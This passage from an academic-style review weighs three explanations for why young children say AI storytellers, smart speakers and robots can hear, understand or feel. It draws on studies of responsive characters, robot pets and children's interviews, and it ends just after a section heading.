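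Gambino and colleagues agree that people follow social scripts without thinking, but suggest that people now have scripts made for machines. Fewer than 40 per cent of American households had a computer in 1997, compared with more than 80 per cent in 2016, and many people now talk to a voice assistant regularly. They argue that after enough of these encounters, people may follow what they have learned about talking machines as automatically as they follow the rules for talking to people.

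This could well apply to the children who met Fluffo, since nearly all of them had used a smart speaker. A child's script might be to say the device's name, speak clearly, wait for an answer and not bother with thanks. "It can hear me" would then be practical knowledge about talking devices and would not imply a humanlike mind. The suggestion works less well for sadness, because a child would not normally learn about that from a smart speaker. Gambino and colleagues accept that researchers still have to find out what these scripts contain, and recommend open-ended questions and studies that follow people over time. Until researchers do this, they could attribute almost any departure from the human rules to a machine script.

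A defender of the media equation could also argue that when a young child says Fluffo can hear, the answer is an automatic social response with no settled belief behind it. The child has just been talking with something that answered back, so when a friendly adult asks whether Fluffo can hear, yes is the reply that fits. This is testable, because Reeves and Nass hold that people can think their way out of such responses when they have the time and attention. A researcher could ask how Fluffo hears, or whether it would still hear with its microphone covered, and then repeat the original question. Children who answered automatically should often change their answer, while those who really believe Fluffo can hear should keep it and be able to say what follows from it.

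However, this argument also weakens Nass and Moon's case, which relies on adults being sincere when they deny that computers deserve human treatment. Adults know the approved answer, so their denial can be a reflex, just as a child's yes can. The adults' answers may still deserve more weight, because people who write programs can explain why a computer has no feelings, while few 5-year-olds could explain how Fluffo hears.

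## Second view: children detect real responsiveness

The second view is that children call an AI storyteller responsive because it is. If a child tells Fluffo that her dragon is afraid of the dark, and the dragon asks for a lamp in the next line of the story, her words have reached the machine and changed what it did. She can notice this without knowing how Fluffo hears. On this view, "It can hear me" is an observation, much like noticing that a shop door opens when somebody walks up to it, and the child is not misapplying a social rule.

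For this view to hold, children must be able to detect contingency and must use it when they judge what a machine can do. There is good evidence that they can detect it from infancy. There is much less evidence that they base their judgements on it, because most experiments with responsive machines have measured how much children learn or talk.

### Infants and a furry object

*Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2021) describes an early experiment by Watson in which two-month-olds could move their heads to make a toy above their crib react. The infants began moving their heads more and cooed and smiled at the toy. Infants whose toy moved regardless of what they did showed no comparable reaction.

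Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, tested whether 12-month-olds would treat a responsive object as something that can look at things. The object was brown, furry and about the size of a dog, and hidden experimenters controlled a beeper and a light inside it. It faced the infant for a minute, then gave a long beep and turned towards one of two lamps. Johnson and colleagues counted the infant's looks in the same direction and subtracted those in the opposite direction.

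Some infants saw an object with eyes, a nose and ears, and others saw one with no face. For some, the object beeped when they made a sound and flashed when they moved. For the rest, it beeped and flashed as often as it had for another infant, but regardless of what they did. This yoked control ensures that any difference between the two groups comes from whether the object responded to them, rather than from how much it beeped and flashed.

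In *The Attribution of Intentionality to Novel Objects*, Johnson (1997) had 53 college students watch somebody else talk with the same object. She counted how many described it in mental terms, for example by writing that it "wanted to talk".

| Object | Infants: looks the way it turned, minus looks the other way | Students who used mental terms |
|---|---|---|
| Face, reacted | 1.54 | 67% |
| Face, did not react | 1.18 | 83% |
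| No face, reacted | 1.35 | 77% |
| No face, did not react | −0.46 | 6% |

Infants followed the "gaze" of a faceless, furry object if it had beeped in response to them for a minute, but not if it hadn't responded to them. A fifth group met an adult stranger instead and followed the stranger's gaze hardly more (a score of 1.62) than other infants followed the responsive objects.

The result gives the second view only limited support, because a face worked nearly as well as contingency, and having both produced no more gaze-following than having one. A face is not evidence that an object is responding, so infants cannot have been relying on real responsiveness alone. The procedure also mixed two kinds of evidence, since infants in the responsive groups saw the object respond to another person as well as to themselves. Before the minute began, an assistant greeted the object and waved goodbye.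 The responsive object turned to her, beeped back and flashed its light, while the unresponsive one did nothing.

It is also uncertain what following a gaze implies. Johnson and colleagues favour the idea that infants thought the object had intentions, because infants ignored an object with the same fur, shape and movement as the others, but they accept that their results do not settle the matter. *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, an eye-tracking study, concluded that infants recognised a robot as a plausible partner for interaction but did not treat its gaze as referring to anything. Infants may recognise something as a partner earlier, and more easily, than they credit it with a mind.

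Infants seem to notice the content of replies as well as their timing. Tauzin and Gergely showed 10-month-olds videos of two unfamiliar shapes that took turns playing sequences of three sounds. In one version, the second shape always copied the first. In another, its sounds were random, and in a third they partly matched, so that the reply to A–B–C might be A–D–E. When one of the shapes later turned towards an object, infants looked more at that object only if they had seen the partly matching exchange. Tauzin and Gergely argue that replies in real communication also match only in part, since a perfect copy adds no information and a random reply is unrelated to what the partner produced.

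The differences were small, and beeping shapes are very different from a 5-year-old's conversation. But if older children use a similar standard, a toy that only repeats their words should impress them less than one that builds on their ideas. Fluffo did the latter when it restated a child's idea and continued the story.

### Nodding at the right moment

A child telling a story gets few full replies, so she has to judge her listener by small signals such as a nod or an "mm". Researchers working with Tega, a small robot with an animated face, tested whether children notice when these signals are well timed. They recorded kindergarten children telling stories and worked out when young listeners tend to react. Under one of their rules, the robot gives a signal when the speaker's pitch rises or falls by at least a quarter and a 0.4-second pause follows.

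Children with an average age of six then told stories to two identical Tegas at once. One robot followed the rules, and the other made the same kinds of movement and sound about every five and a half seconds, whatever the child was doing. When asked to give a sticker to the better and more interested listener, 15 of 20 children chose the robot that followed the rules. A split that lopsided would come up by chance about one time in 25. While talking, the children also looked at that robot slightly more, for 18.5 per cent of the session against 14.6 per cent for the other.

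However, while the children could apparently tell the two robots apart when they had to choose, they gave both close to the top score when asked how much each had enjoyed the story. Four of the children who preferred the badly timed robot said that it made fewer "mmm" sounds, so some of them may have heard the other robot's signals as interruptions.

This experiment comes close to isolating contingency, because the robots shared a body, a name and a set of gestures. But the well-timed robot also adjusted its excitement to the child's voice, and the other looked at the child at random.

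Neither robot processed any words, so a child who recited the alphabet with feeling could have received the same nods. The children who gave the first robot their sticker were right that its signals depended on their speech, but wrong if they thought it was interested in the plot, and the sticker question did not separate these two beliefs.

### Elinor answers back

The largest experiments on responsive characters use *Elinor Wonders Why*, an American television cartoon about a curious young rabbit. Many children's programmes already imitate conversation by having a character ask the viewer a question, wait for a fixed time and then say something that would fit any answer. Xu, Vigil and colleagues (2022) write in *Elinor's Talking to Me!* that children often realise they cannot influence what such a character says.

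The conversational Elinor responds more closely to what the child says. Speech recognition software transcribes the child's words, and a second program sorts them into one of several categories that the designers prepared, each with its own reply. If no category fits, Elinor asks the question again in an easier form, and if that fails too, she explains the answer. Unlike a large language model, the system does not write new replies, so it can respond to the child only within limits that its designers set.

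Xu, Vigil and colleagues (2022), in *Contingent interaction with a television character promotes children's science learning and engagement*, tested an episode about honey on 77 children aged 4 to 6. About half watched the ordinary broadcast. The rest watched a version in which the television character, Elinor, asked nine questions and replied to the children's answers. The software classified about 86 per cent of these answers correctly. On a science test afterwards, the children who talked with Elinor scored 16.0 out of 28, compared with 13.5 for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

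This experiment also used three questions, such as "Can Elinor understand what you say?", to score how responsive children thought Elinor was, from 0 to 6. Children who had talked with Elinor gave her 4.00 on average, and the others gave her 2.78 (p = 0.006). The two groups hardly differed in how attached they were to her or in whether they saw her as a role model.

This result is the best evidence for the second view among the Elinor experiments. Elinor had the same face and voice in both versions, and the children who got real answers mainly changed their opinion of what she could do. General warmth towards her should have raised the other scores too, although one episode may be too short for attachment to grow.

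But the broadcast Elinor did not ask viewers questions or wait for answers, so the versions differed in social cues as well as in contingency. Children who watched this ordinary cartoon, which could not respond to them, still gave Elinor 2.78 for responsiveness, nearly half the available points. Real responsiveness can explain at most the rise from 2.78 to 4.00, so something else must explain the broadcast version's score.

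Xu, He and colleagues added the missing comparison in a later, preregistered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*. They showed two episodes to 246 children aged about 4 to 7, nearly all Hispanic. One group talked with the responsive Elinor, a second got the same questions followed by a pause and a generic reply, and a third watched the broadcast. The groups averaged 28.4, 26.9 and 25.1 out of 45, respectively, on the science test. After adjustment for age, language and prior knowledge, the advantage of real replies over generic ones was 0.16 standard deviations. This difference was just significant (p = 0.046), but not when the analysis included four children with unusually low scores (p = 0.06).

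The children's behaviour during the episodes is more informative. At the first question, before Elinor had replied to anything, the two groups were about equally likely to answer. With each further question, the odds that a child would answer rose by about 5 per cent in the group that got real replies and fell by about 0.5 per cent in the other. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to the children's perception of whether Elinor was responding to them.

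That is probably part of the explanation, but the responsive Elinor was also a better teacher. She gave hints, corrected mistakes and encouraged children who stayed silent, and any of these could keep a child talking. Children in the other group still answered about 69 per cent of the questions, even though their character ignored what they said. The researchers had told all the children to answer, so this is weak evidence that they were following the social rule of answering when spoken to, as a defender of the media equation could argue.

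The timing of a reply may matter more to young children than its content. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Carter and others with the cartoon *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*. Children answered 35 per cent of Mickey's questions when he praised them after a fixed ten seconds, and 73 per cent when a hidden experimenter triggered the praise as soon as they finished speaking. Replies that also fitted what the child had said did not raise the rate further. If children judge by timing, a machine can seem to understand them without processing what they say.

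*Examining Children's Scientific Misconceptions from an Educational Video*, a 2026 conference abstract, adds a human partner to the comparison. The 124 children, aged 4 to 7, watched the episode about snakes shedding their skin and either talked with an AI Elinor, talked with a human, got generic replies or had no interaction. Those with the AI showed the fewest misconceptions (11.6 per cent), which the abstract attributes to the AI's contingent dialogue. But a human partner can be at least as responsive as this software, so responsiveness alone would not explain why the AI group did better, though the AI's prepared explanations might. The abstract gives no figure for the human group, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

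Neither of these later trials reports asking children whether Elinor could hear or understand them. Their results show that responsive characters help children learn and take part, but don't establish what children think such a character is. Other researchers have studied whether children also believe a responsive character more, using pairs of robots and Elinor.

### Accurate and excessive attributions

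Suppose a child says that the storyteller heard her, is listening to her, remembers her and likes her dragon. We can sort these claims by what she would expect to happen next if she believed them.

If the storyteller heard the child say "dragon", she should expect a dragon in the reply, and there usually is one. "It heard me" is therefore accurate in the practical sense that matters to her. "It understood me" is accurate in the same sense when the reply uses her idea, although the storyteller can mishear a word and still reply fluently, as with the soda in the cave.

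If an AI storyteller listens to a child as a person would, she should also expect it to notice when she gasps mid-story. The *Tinker Tales* app would miss the gasp because its voice input is off at that point. A system's memory can also differ from a person's. It can bring back a dragon from ten minutes earlier because the text of the conversation is still in its prompt. It can do so tomorrow only if the designers chose to save that text, whereas a friend who remembered the dragon today would normally still remember it tomorrow.

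The claim that it likes her dragon goes furthest beyond the evidence. Elinor says "That is a great idea!" when an answer falls into the right category. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026), which is about users in general, argues that training pushes conversational AI towards replies that avoid friction, so its feedback depends too little on how people behave. A storyteller that calls every idea wonderful may respond to the dragon as a subject, but it doesn't respond to the quality of the idea, so its praise is no sign that it liked this particular dragon.

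The second view can explain these excessive attributions if it also assumes that children generalize from their experience with people. Most of the partners that have ever answered a 5-year-old in conversation were people, and people who answer usually also pay attention, remember and care. A child can sensibly infer the rest from the answer, even though the inference fails for machines. But this is very close to Reeves and Nass's own explanation, in which people treat whatever behaves socially as a person because anything that did so used to be one. The second view differs from theirs only in how it explains the accurate attributions.

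Experience should also help children correct excessive expectations of a machine. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) summarises earlier research in which children repeated or rephrased what they had said when a conversation with a machine broke down, and gradually learned what the machine could understand. If children are detecting real responsiveness, they should learn from these failures and think less of the machine after each one.

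### Holding the social cues fixed

Researchers could test the two views against each other by keeping the voice, face, name and pauses the same and varying only how much the replies depend on the child. The second view predicts that children will attribute more hearing and understanding to the machine when its replies depend more on them. If a voice and a face are enough to trigger a social response, these attributions should stay about the same.

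A direct test could use the yoked control from the infant experiments. Two groups of children would tell stories to the same red panda. One group would hear replies to what they had said, and the other would hear replies that the system had produced for a different child. A third group could tell stories to a plain speaker that gave responsive replies. If children judge only by the replies, the speaker should score as high as the responsive panda. Kim and colleagues made no such comparison for Fluffo.

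Experiments that asked children about responsive and unresponsive robots have varied other features at the same time, or have found mixed results. Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, showed 120 Korean children aged 3 to 5 videos of an adult with a humanoid robot called Vex. Five-year-olds were more likely to say Vex was alive when it responded to the adult, and they sometimes relied on its responses when judging whether it could think or feel. But the responsive Vex also had a humanlike voice and suitable facial expressions, while the unresponsive one recited meaningless syllables.

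*Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* describes a study in which children of the same ages played with robot animals and answered questions such as whether the animal could hear. The 3-year-olds' answers did not depend on whether the animal reacted to them, but older children attributed fewer biological properties to an animal that did not react. The 3-year-olds' result fits poorly with the second view. If infants already detect contingency, 3-year-olds should be able to as well, so they may notice it without yet basing their answers on it.

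A defender of the media equation could reasonably reply that contingency may itself be a social cue. Nass and Moon's list of cues includes responding on the basis of several earlier inputs. A machine would then trigger the script for a conversation when its answers were fitting but not when they were random. The media equation would therefore also predict that attributions rise and fall with contingency.

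*Contingency Is Not Enough* (Beier and Carey, 2013) provides some support for this reply. Infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an experimenter interact with a faceless furry object, which beeped in reply with the same timing in every condition. The infants later followed the object's "gaze" if he had chatted to it, or smiled and clapped his hands at it. They did not if he had knocked two sticks together with a blank expression, even when he had stared at the object throughout. Since the timing never varied, the infants must have been responding to whether the exchange looked social. Beier and Carey suggest, as one explanation, that infants match what they see to a familiar schema of how two people interact, which is much like a script.

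Adults behaved similarly. Eleven of 19 described the object in mental terms after watching a conversation with it, but only two of 17 did so after watching the sticks. They obviously knew it was a prop, so their wording looks more like an automatic social response than a discovery about the object.

These participants only watched, but a child with a storyteller takes part. Beier and Carey point out that when infants set off the responses themselves, almost any action seems to work, including kicking a leg or moving their eyes, and they suspect a different mechanism is involved. Friendly treatment is not enough either, since only six of 20 adults used mental terms when the experimenter chatted to an object that stayed silent.

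How far the effect spreads could still separate the two views. A conversation script concerns the whole partner, so triggering it should make children more polite to the machine and more willing to say that it has feelings. A child who has only noticed that the replies depend on her words has a reason to say that the machine hears and understands, but no reason to say that it is ever sad. The first Elinor experiment gives some support to the narrower effect, but children were asked whether they wanted to be friends with Elinor, not whether they thought she could be lonely.

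## Third view: children believe in a machine mind or pretend there is one

*He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020) describes a 5-year-old boy who said that his family's Google Home, a speaker that answers spoken questions, was three years old and, like him, preferred blue to red. He missed it when he was out and thought it missed him too. Noticing that the speaker's answers fit his questions would give him no reason to think that it misses him. The third view explains such remarks by how the child thinks of the machine. He may sincerely believe it has a mind, or he may know it doesn't and be pretending, as he would with a teddy bear.

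A child who believes a machine has a mind and a child who is pretending it does can give an interviewer the same answers. But only the believer is wrong about the machine and may act on the mistake.

### Why a 5-year-old might believe it

The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out an influential theory of anthropomorphism in *On seeing human* (2007). Nass and Moon had rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation of how adults treat computers, but Epley and colleagues ask when people are likely to anthropomorphise, and they name three factors.

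One factor is knowledge. People know more about human beings than about most other things, so they tend to start from this knowledge when something unfamiliar begins to act. They can then correct it using what they know about the thing itself. An adult who hears a smart speaker say "I'm happy to help" knows something about software and recorded voices. A 5-year-old has lived with people all her life and has probably never heard of a language model, so she is likely to keep her first guess that the speaker is like a person.

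Another reason is the wish to explain and predict what a machine will do. Supposing that it wants things helps a child guess what it will do next, and she needs that help most when its behaviour is puzzling, as a smart speaker's often is. Lovato (2019) lent speakers to 40 families with a child aged 5 to 8 for about two weeks for *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?*. The software transcribed about 90 per cent of the children's questions correctly, but its answers addressed the question only about half the time. A child who can't see why the speaker answers one question and not the next might conclude that it sometimes doesn't feel like answering.

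On the second view, each such failure should lower a child's opinion of the machine. But if she is looking for an explanation, a few unexplained failures might make it seem to have a will of its own.

The last factor is the wish for company, which should make lonely people readier to see a mind in a machine. It seems the weakest of the three at explaining what 5-year-olds say in general, since most of them are rarely alone, but it could explain why some children become more attached than others. One 6-year-old in Garg and Sengupta's study, who had mild depression and anxiety, called the speaker in her room Ella, after her best friend, who had died. She said that she liked Ella and could call her to visit. Her mother found this creepy but was glad that her daughter felt comfortable talking to something. Epley and colleagues' theory fits this case well, but the girl had also dressed the speaker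 in a silk scarf, as a child might dress a doll, so we can't tell from her remarks whether she believed it had a mind or was pretending.

### What children say about smart speakers

Garg and Sengupta interviewed 18 families who already owned a Google Home and collected the devices' voice logs, which included 10,315 commands from 25 children. The 5- to 7-year-olds said the speaker had feelings, thoughts and intentions. They also thought its voice belonged to a person who might appear in real life. This last belief is closer to treating the speaker as a telephone, with somebody at the other end, than to believing in a machine mind.

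Children over seven asked the speaker similar personal questions, but mostly to play with it or test it. When it failed, they called it "a really stupid machine". Only seven of the children were between 5 and 7 at the time of the study, although early records from five others covered the same ages. Garg and Sengupta also chose families in which a child actively used the speaker, so the youngest children may have been unusually fond of it.

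One girl, who was four when she began, asked the speaker "Do you love me?" at least every other week for six months. It replied with a short quiz and then told her what sort of friends they were, choosing from a fixed list. Her mother said that the girl counted it as a best friend until she asked again and got a different result. This looks more like belief than pretence, because a child who pretends that her teddy loves her makes up the answer herself, while this girl asked the speaker and accepted its answer. However, children also accept the result of a dice roll in a board game.

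Girouard and Danovitch (2021), in *Is the Device Always Right?*, found that children aged 4 and 5 attributed more humanlike characteristics to an unfamiliar voice assistant than 7- and 8-year-olds did. With Streble, they found a similar trend among 6- to 10-year-olds judging a familiar assistant. This fits the knowledge factor, since older children know more about machines. But older children may also be better at recognising when a researcher wants a literal answer, which would produce the same trend if the younger children were pretending.

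Children don't attribute a mind to every machine that acts by itself. For *The minds of machines* (2023), Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about the talking speaker Alexa, a humanoid robot and the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum. According to Duke University's *Roomba your pet and Alexa your friend*, the children said Alexa can think, choose to speak and have emotions. They thought the Roomba moves around by itself but has no feelings or mental abilities.

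A child can call something a machine and still think it has a mind. When Xu and Warschauer (2020) asked 3- to 6-year-olds what a Google Assistant was, only 17 per cent called it a human or a girl, all of them 3-year-olds. The 6-year-olds all classed it as an artefact. Yet most of the children thought it could think and remember, although fewer thought it had emotions. The title of Andries and Robertson's 2023 study of smart speakers in homes, *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, shows that yes-or-no questions about feelings are also a problem, because a child who thinks Alexa has a few has no good answer to them.

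Experience with machines may teach children that a thing can be intelligent without being alive. Bernstein (2006), in *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life*, found that children who had seen little of robots tended to call a robot intelligent if they also thought it was alive. Among children with more exposure, the two judgements were less closely related, and these children attributed more intelligence to robots. This does not fit well with the simplest version of the knowledge factor, in which children attribute less to machines as they learn about them. However, Bernstein only compared children who already differed in experience, so some other difference between them may explain the result.

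### Between living and not living

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) propose that a robot that is neither a person nor a mere thing may need a category of its own. Ninety children, thirty each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent fifteen minutes with the humanoid robot Robovie. It shook hands, showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug, which 94 per cent gave. A second experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in the game to put it in a closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair, that the experimenter's remark about its being just a robot hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark.

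In a 50-minute interview afterwards, 79 per cent of the children said Robovie was intelligent and 60 per cent said it had feelings. The figure for feelings was 67 per cent at age 9, 70 per cent at 12 and 43 per cent at 15. When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14 per cent said yes and 48 per cent said no. The other 38 per cent said it was in between or fitted neither description. One child called it "half living, half not".

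Kahn and colleagues compare this to showing people something orange and asking whether it is red or yellow. People may refuse to choose because orange is a colour of its own. The researchers suggest that robots like Robovie may likewise become a new kind of being, "technologically alive", although they call this highly speculative.

The proposal would explain how a child can call a speaker a machine and still say that it has feelings. But people also say "in between" when they are unsure, and nearly half of the children said that Robovie wasn't alive. If children have a new category, they should use it to draw conclusions. For example, if they learn that Robovie forgets things when its battery runs out, they should expect the same of an unfamiliar talking robot, but not of a person or a toaster. Kahn and colleagues did not test this.

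Robovie also differed from an AI storyteller in ways that encouraged belief. A hidden person controlled it, so there was a real mind behind its behaviour. When the interviewer mentioned a child who thought that somebody at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81 per cent said that this child was wrong. Robovie had also just told the children that it had feelings, so those who agreed that it did may have believed it because Robovie said so.

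### The machine as a character

Clark and Fischer offer a very different account in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023). They ask why people who know a robot is an artefact still talk to it as if it were somebody. They argue that people treat the robot as a depiction of a character, much as they treat a puppet or an actor on stage. Someone watching a puppet can attend to the felt and the hand inside it, to how the felt represents a face, or to the character, such as a vain frog. People switch between these without confusion. They talk to the frog and laugh at its vanity while knowing that a puppeteer is responsible for what it says.

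This account reinterprets some of the evidence for the media equation. Reeves and Nass thought that the senator who asked Shari Lewis whether she agreed with her puppet had responded automatically. Clark and Fischer could say that he had joined in the performance, as people do with puppets, and that the other senators didn't laugh at once because he had done nothing odd.

People can respond to a depiction without the effort usually associated with pretending. A child who gallops on a broom has to imagine the horse, but the audience at a puppet show can easily imagine that the frog is cross. The audience must still recognise that it is watching a depiction, and this is the main difficulty in applying the account to 5-year-olds. A puppet's rods and strings may be visible, and its puppeteer can take a bow. A smart speaker gives a child no comparable sign that it is a depiction, and she may not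 know that anybody wrote its software.

Storytelling makes the depiction account more plausible. A child who is inventing a dragon is already pretending when the red panda speaks, and adults have told her that the panda comes from the mountains. If she then says that it can be sad, she may be continuing the game. A paper by Severson and Woodard in the collection *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Anthropomorphism* reports that role play and anthropomorphism are associated in children. This could be because imaginative children keep pretending during the interview, or because practice at inventing minds makes it easier to believe in them.

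### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

The most useful comparison between a machine and a toy comes from a study that predates language models. In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (2004), Kahn, Friedman and colleagues let 80 children, from nearly three to just over six years old, play with a stuffed dog and with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. AIBO could walk, look for a ball and respond to touch. The children answered questions about each dog while they played with it.

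The children gave almost the same answers about both dogs. Across five questions such as whether the dog was alive or could die, they attributed life to AIBO in an average of 25 per cent of answers and to the stuffed dog in 20 per cent. On questions about mental states, such as whether it could feel happy, the figures were 66 and 64 per cent. On friendship, the stuffed dog scored slightly higher, at 82 per cent against 76 for AIBO. But the children behaved very differently with the two dogs.

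| Behaviour | Times with AIBO | Times with the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Affection, such as petting or hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Exploring its body | 221 | 150 |
| Startling or being wary | 143 | 1 |
| Expecting it to respond, as by offering a ball | 683 | 180 |
| Rough handling, hitting or throwing | 39 | 184 |
| Making it move or speak, as in play | 20 | 207 |

Kahn, Friedman and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that the children weren't merely playing with AIBO as they played with the toy. They argue that children who flinched when AIBO moved evidently thought it might be a threat.

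The figures show that the children could tell the dogs apart, but they are weaker evidence that the children believed AIBO had a mind. A child could have behaved this way while thinking of AIBO as a very good toy. People also flinch at a jack-in-the-box without believing it has a mind. AIBO moved by itself, so nobody needed to hop it across the floor, and the children had good reason to expect a response because AIBO often gave one.

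The answers about the stuffed dog are harder to explain as belief. A stuffed dog does nothing, yet children attributed mental states to it about as often as to the robot. If they were pretending about the dog, then neither similar answers about a robot nor the yes answers about Fluffo can by themselves show belief.

### Telling belief from pretence

A better test would look for situations, such as errors, in which believing and pretending lead to different behaviour. If a storyteller gets a child's name wrong, a child who is pretending can make the mistake part of the story, or stop playing and ask an adult to fix the machine. A child who believes the machine has a mind might let the mistake pass to spare its feelings.

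Some of the children who met Robovie spared its feelings. Robovie complimented each child on their orange shoes, although the shoes were not orange, and 58 per cent did not correct it. When the interviewer asked why, 37 per cent mentioned politeness or awkwardness, and only 8 per cent said that correcting it would have been pointless. One child said they had only just met Robovie and didn't want to embarrass it. Reeves and Nass would expect the politeness, but concern about a robot's embarrassment isn't mindless in Nass and Moon's sense, because it refers to the robot's mind. However, the children may have thought of these reasons only when the interviewer asked.

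Children's reactions when somebody switches the machine off or puts it away should be more revealing. A child who believes that the machine has a mind should worry about how it is getting on without her, while a child who is pretending can end the game whenever she likes. Of the children who met Robovie, 54 per cent said that it was wrong to put it in the closet, compared with 98 per cent for a person and none for a broom. But people also think that Cinderella's stepmother treats her unfairly, even though they know Cinderella is fictional, so a moral judgement about Robovie doesn't prove that a child believes it has a mind.

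Hardly any of the children spoke up for Robovie at the time, which is surprising if they thought an adult was shutting a frightened creature in the dark. Children in a laboratory may not like to contradict an adult, though. In the interview, only 14 per cent said a person couldn't own Robovie. That would be strange if they thought of it as a person, but less so if they thought of it as something like a dog.

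Children's reasons for protecting a machine are also useful evidence. When Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025) asked children whether it was all right to leave Alexa in the cold or throw it in a box, many of the reasons were about waste. One child compared damaging an Alexa to buying a house and smashing it. By contrast, 44 per cent of the children who met Robovie objected to putting it in the closet on grounds of fairness or the robot's well-being.

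The boy who thought his speaker missed him gives better evidence of belief than most of these answers do. He was describing what he thought it felt while he was away, and no game required him to say so.

Whether children follow a machine's advice in real life is another test of belief, because a character's advice in a game normally applies only within the game. In five of the families Garg and Sengupta studied, parents had used a command that made the speaker repeat their words, and said their children always did what the speaker told them. One couple used the command to get their son to eat fruit and vegetables. A father said his child gladly tidied his room because the child believed his best friend was asking.

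That may be true, but many children also brush their teeth when a puppet tells them to, and enjoy it as a game. Belief would be a more likely explanation if a child followed advice that meant giving up something she valued, when no adult was there to play along. After the story, a researcher could have the storyteller ask a child to leave it her favourite sticker so that it wouldn't be lonely. A child who was only playing could refuse or hand over an imaginary sticker.

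### "Do you have to pretend?"

Kahn and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the children who met Robovie were pretending, which Clark had raised about people and robots in a 2008 lecture. First, the children kept to their views for more than an hour, even when the interviewer challenged them to be clearer. Second, their behaviour with Robovie matched what they said about it. Third, Severson had tested directly for pretence in an unpublished 2010 dissertation.

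The first two replies are not very strong, because children can keep up a game for a whole afternoon, and a child who pretends well will also act and speak consistently.

Severson's test is more persuasive. She asked 7- and 10-year-olds about a robot dinosaur called Pleo and several other things, including a stuffed animal and a computer. Whenever a child attributed something to one of them, such as saying that Pleo could feel her touch, Severson asked whether the child had to pretend this. The children acknowledged pretending about the stuffed animal, but not about Pleo. So children of that age can report pretence when asked, and most studies of attribution could easily have included the question.

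Clark and Fischer could still reply that the question measures how much the child has to imagine. A stuffed animal lies still, so she has to make up its reactions. Pleo moves when she touches it, so she doesn't have to pretend that it feels, just as a cinema audience doesn't have to pretend that the hero is frightened. An interviewer could avoid this problem by asking about the depiction itself. After a child says that Fluffo can be sad, the interviewer could ask whether Fluffo is sad only in the story or would still be sad after everyone had gone home.

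The interviewer should ask this separately about each ability, because a child may believe one thing about a storyteller and pretend another. She may be sure that Fluffo hears her, pretend that it lives in the mountains, and be undecided about whether it gets lonely. If children turned out to believe that the storyteller hears them but to treat its sadness as part of the story, responsiveness could explain the first answer and make-believe could explain the second.

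## Do the media-equation results hold for children?

Suppose a computer with no face or voice teaches a child some facts about animals and then asks her how well it did. According to the media equation, she should rate it more kindly when answering on that computer than on a paper form. The other two views don't lead us to expect this. Noticing that a machine reacts to her answers gives her no reason to flatter it, and she would spare its feelings only if she believed or pretended that it had some. A plain computer is therefore a better test of the media equation than Fluffo, because all three views could explain how a child responds to Fluffo's friendly face and fitting replies.

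Reeves and Nass counted children among the groups they had tested, but nearly all their experiments with computers used adults. In *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, Chiasson (2004) repeated three of those experiments with schoolchildren.

### Three games at a school in Saskatoon

Chiasson tested 39 children aged 10 to 12, from two classes at a Canadian elementary school, and 33 university students. Nine in ten of the children used a computer at home. Each person played three games in about an hour, switching between desktop and handheld computers that displayed only text and buttons. Each game had one version with a social feature and one without.

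- **Praise:** The player thought of an animal and the computer tried to guess it. The computer usually got it wrong and asked the player to suggest a question that would help next time. Half the players then read that their suggestion was very good. The others read only that the next round was starting.
- **Politeness:** The computer presented fifteen facts about animals, gave a twelve-question test, marked it and announced that both it and the player had done a good job. Half the players rated it on the same computer and half on paper.
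- **Teams:** Players chose the five most useful of eight items for surviving on a deserted island, read the computer's arguments for its own choices, and could then revise their list. Half belonged to the "blue team" with their "teammate", the Blue Computer. The others were "blue individuals" working with the Green Computer, and nobody mentioned a team.

Chiasson left out the shared evaluation that had mattered most in the original team experiment because she didn't think children should hear that experts would judge them. After each game, players answered questions on five-point scales, such as "very dumb" to "very smart". The table gives the main averages.

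| Measure | Children, with feature | Children, without | Adults, with feature | Adults, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: opinion of the computer (1–5) | 4.10 | 3.78 | 3.71 | 3.31 |
| Praise: opinion of own performance (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Politeness: opinion of the computer (1–5) | 4.49 | 4.03 | 3.86 | 3.68 |
| Teams: number of items changed | 2.30 | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.63 |

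The children answered positively in every version, typically about half a point higher than the adults. Praise made no significant difference to their opinion of the computer or of their own performance, and hardly any to how they felt. Chiasson concludes that there is little evidence of the media equation in children. She writes that none of the three games produced significant differences in the children's responses, but two of her results suggest that some did.

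One is the politeness rating. Children who answered on the same computer gave it 4.49, against 4.03 from those who answered on paper, a difference that easily met Chiasson's strict threshold (p ≤ 0.01 rather than the usual 0.05). Their ratings also varied less, as in the original experiment. However, the two groups rated the tutoring and the marking about the same, although the computer did both. Chiasson also had no group that answered on a second computer, so clicking an answer rather than circling one may account for some of the difference.

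Children in the team version also changed more items after reading the computer's advice. Of the results, this behaviour is the closest to trust. But when Chiasson asked the children how much they trusted the computer's information and how confident they were in their choices, the two groups gave similar answers.

But the children may have been deferring to the experimenter, who kept calling the computer "your teammate" and the final list "your team's choices". The measure is also crude. The computer's picks always included the three items a child had left out, so any new choice counted as taking its advice, even if the child had simply thought more about the problem.

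*Testing the media equation with children* (Chiasson and Gutwin, 2005), the conference paper from this research, covers only praise and teams. It reports no evidence that social features in software significantly affected children. Readers who rely on this paper alone will miss the politeness result, which is the clearest sign that the children responded socially.

### Why the ratings hardly moved

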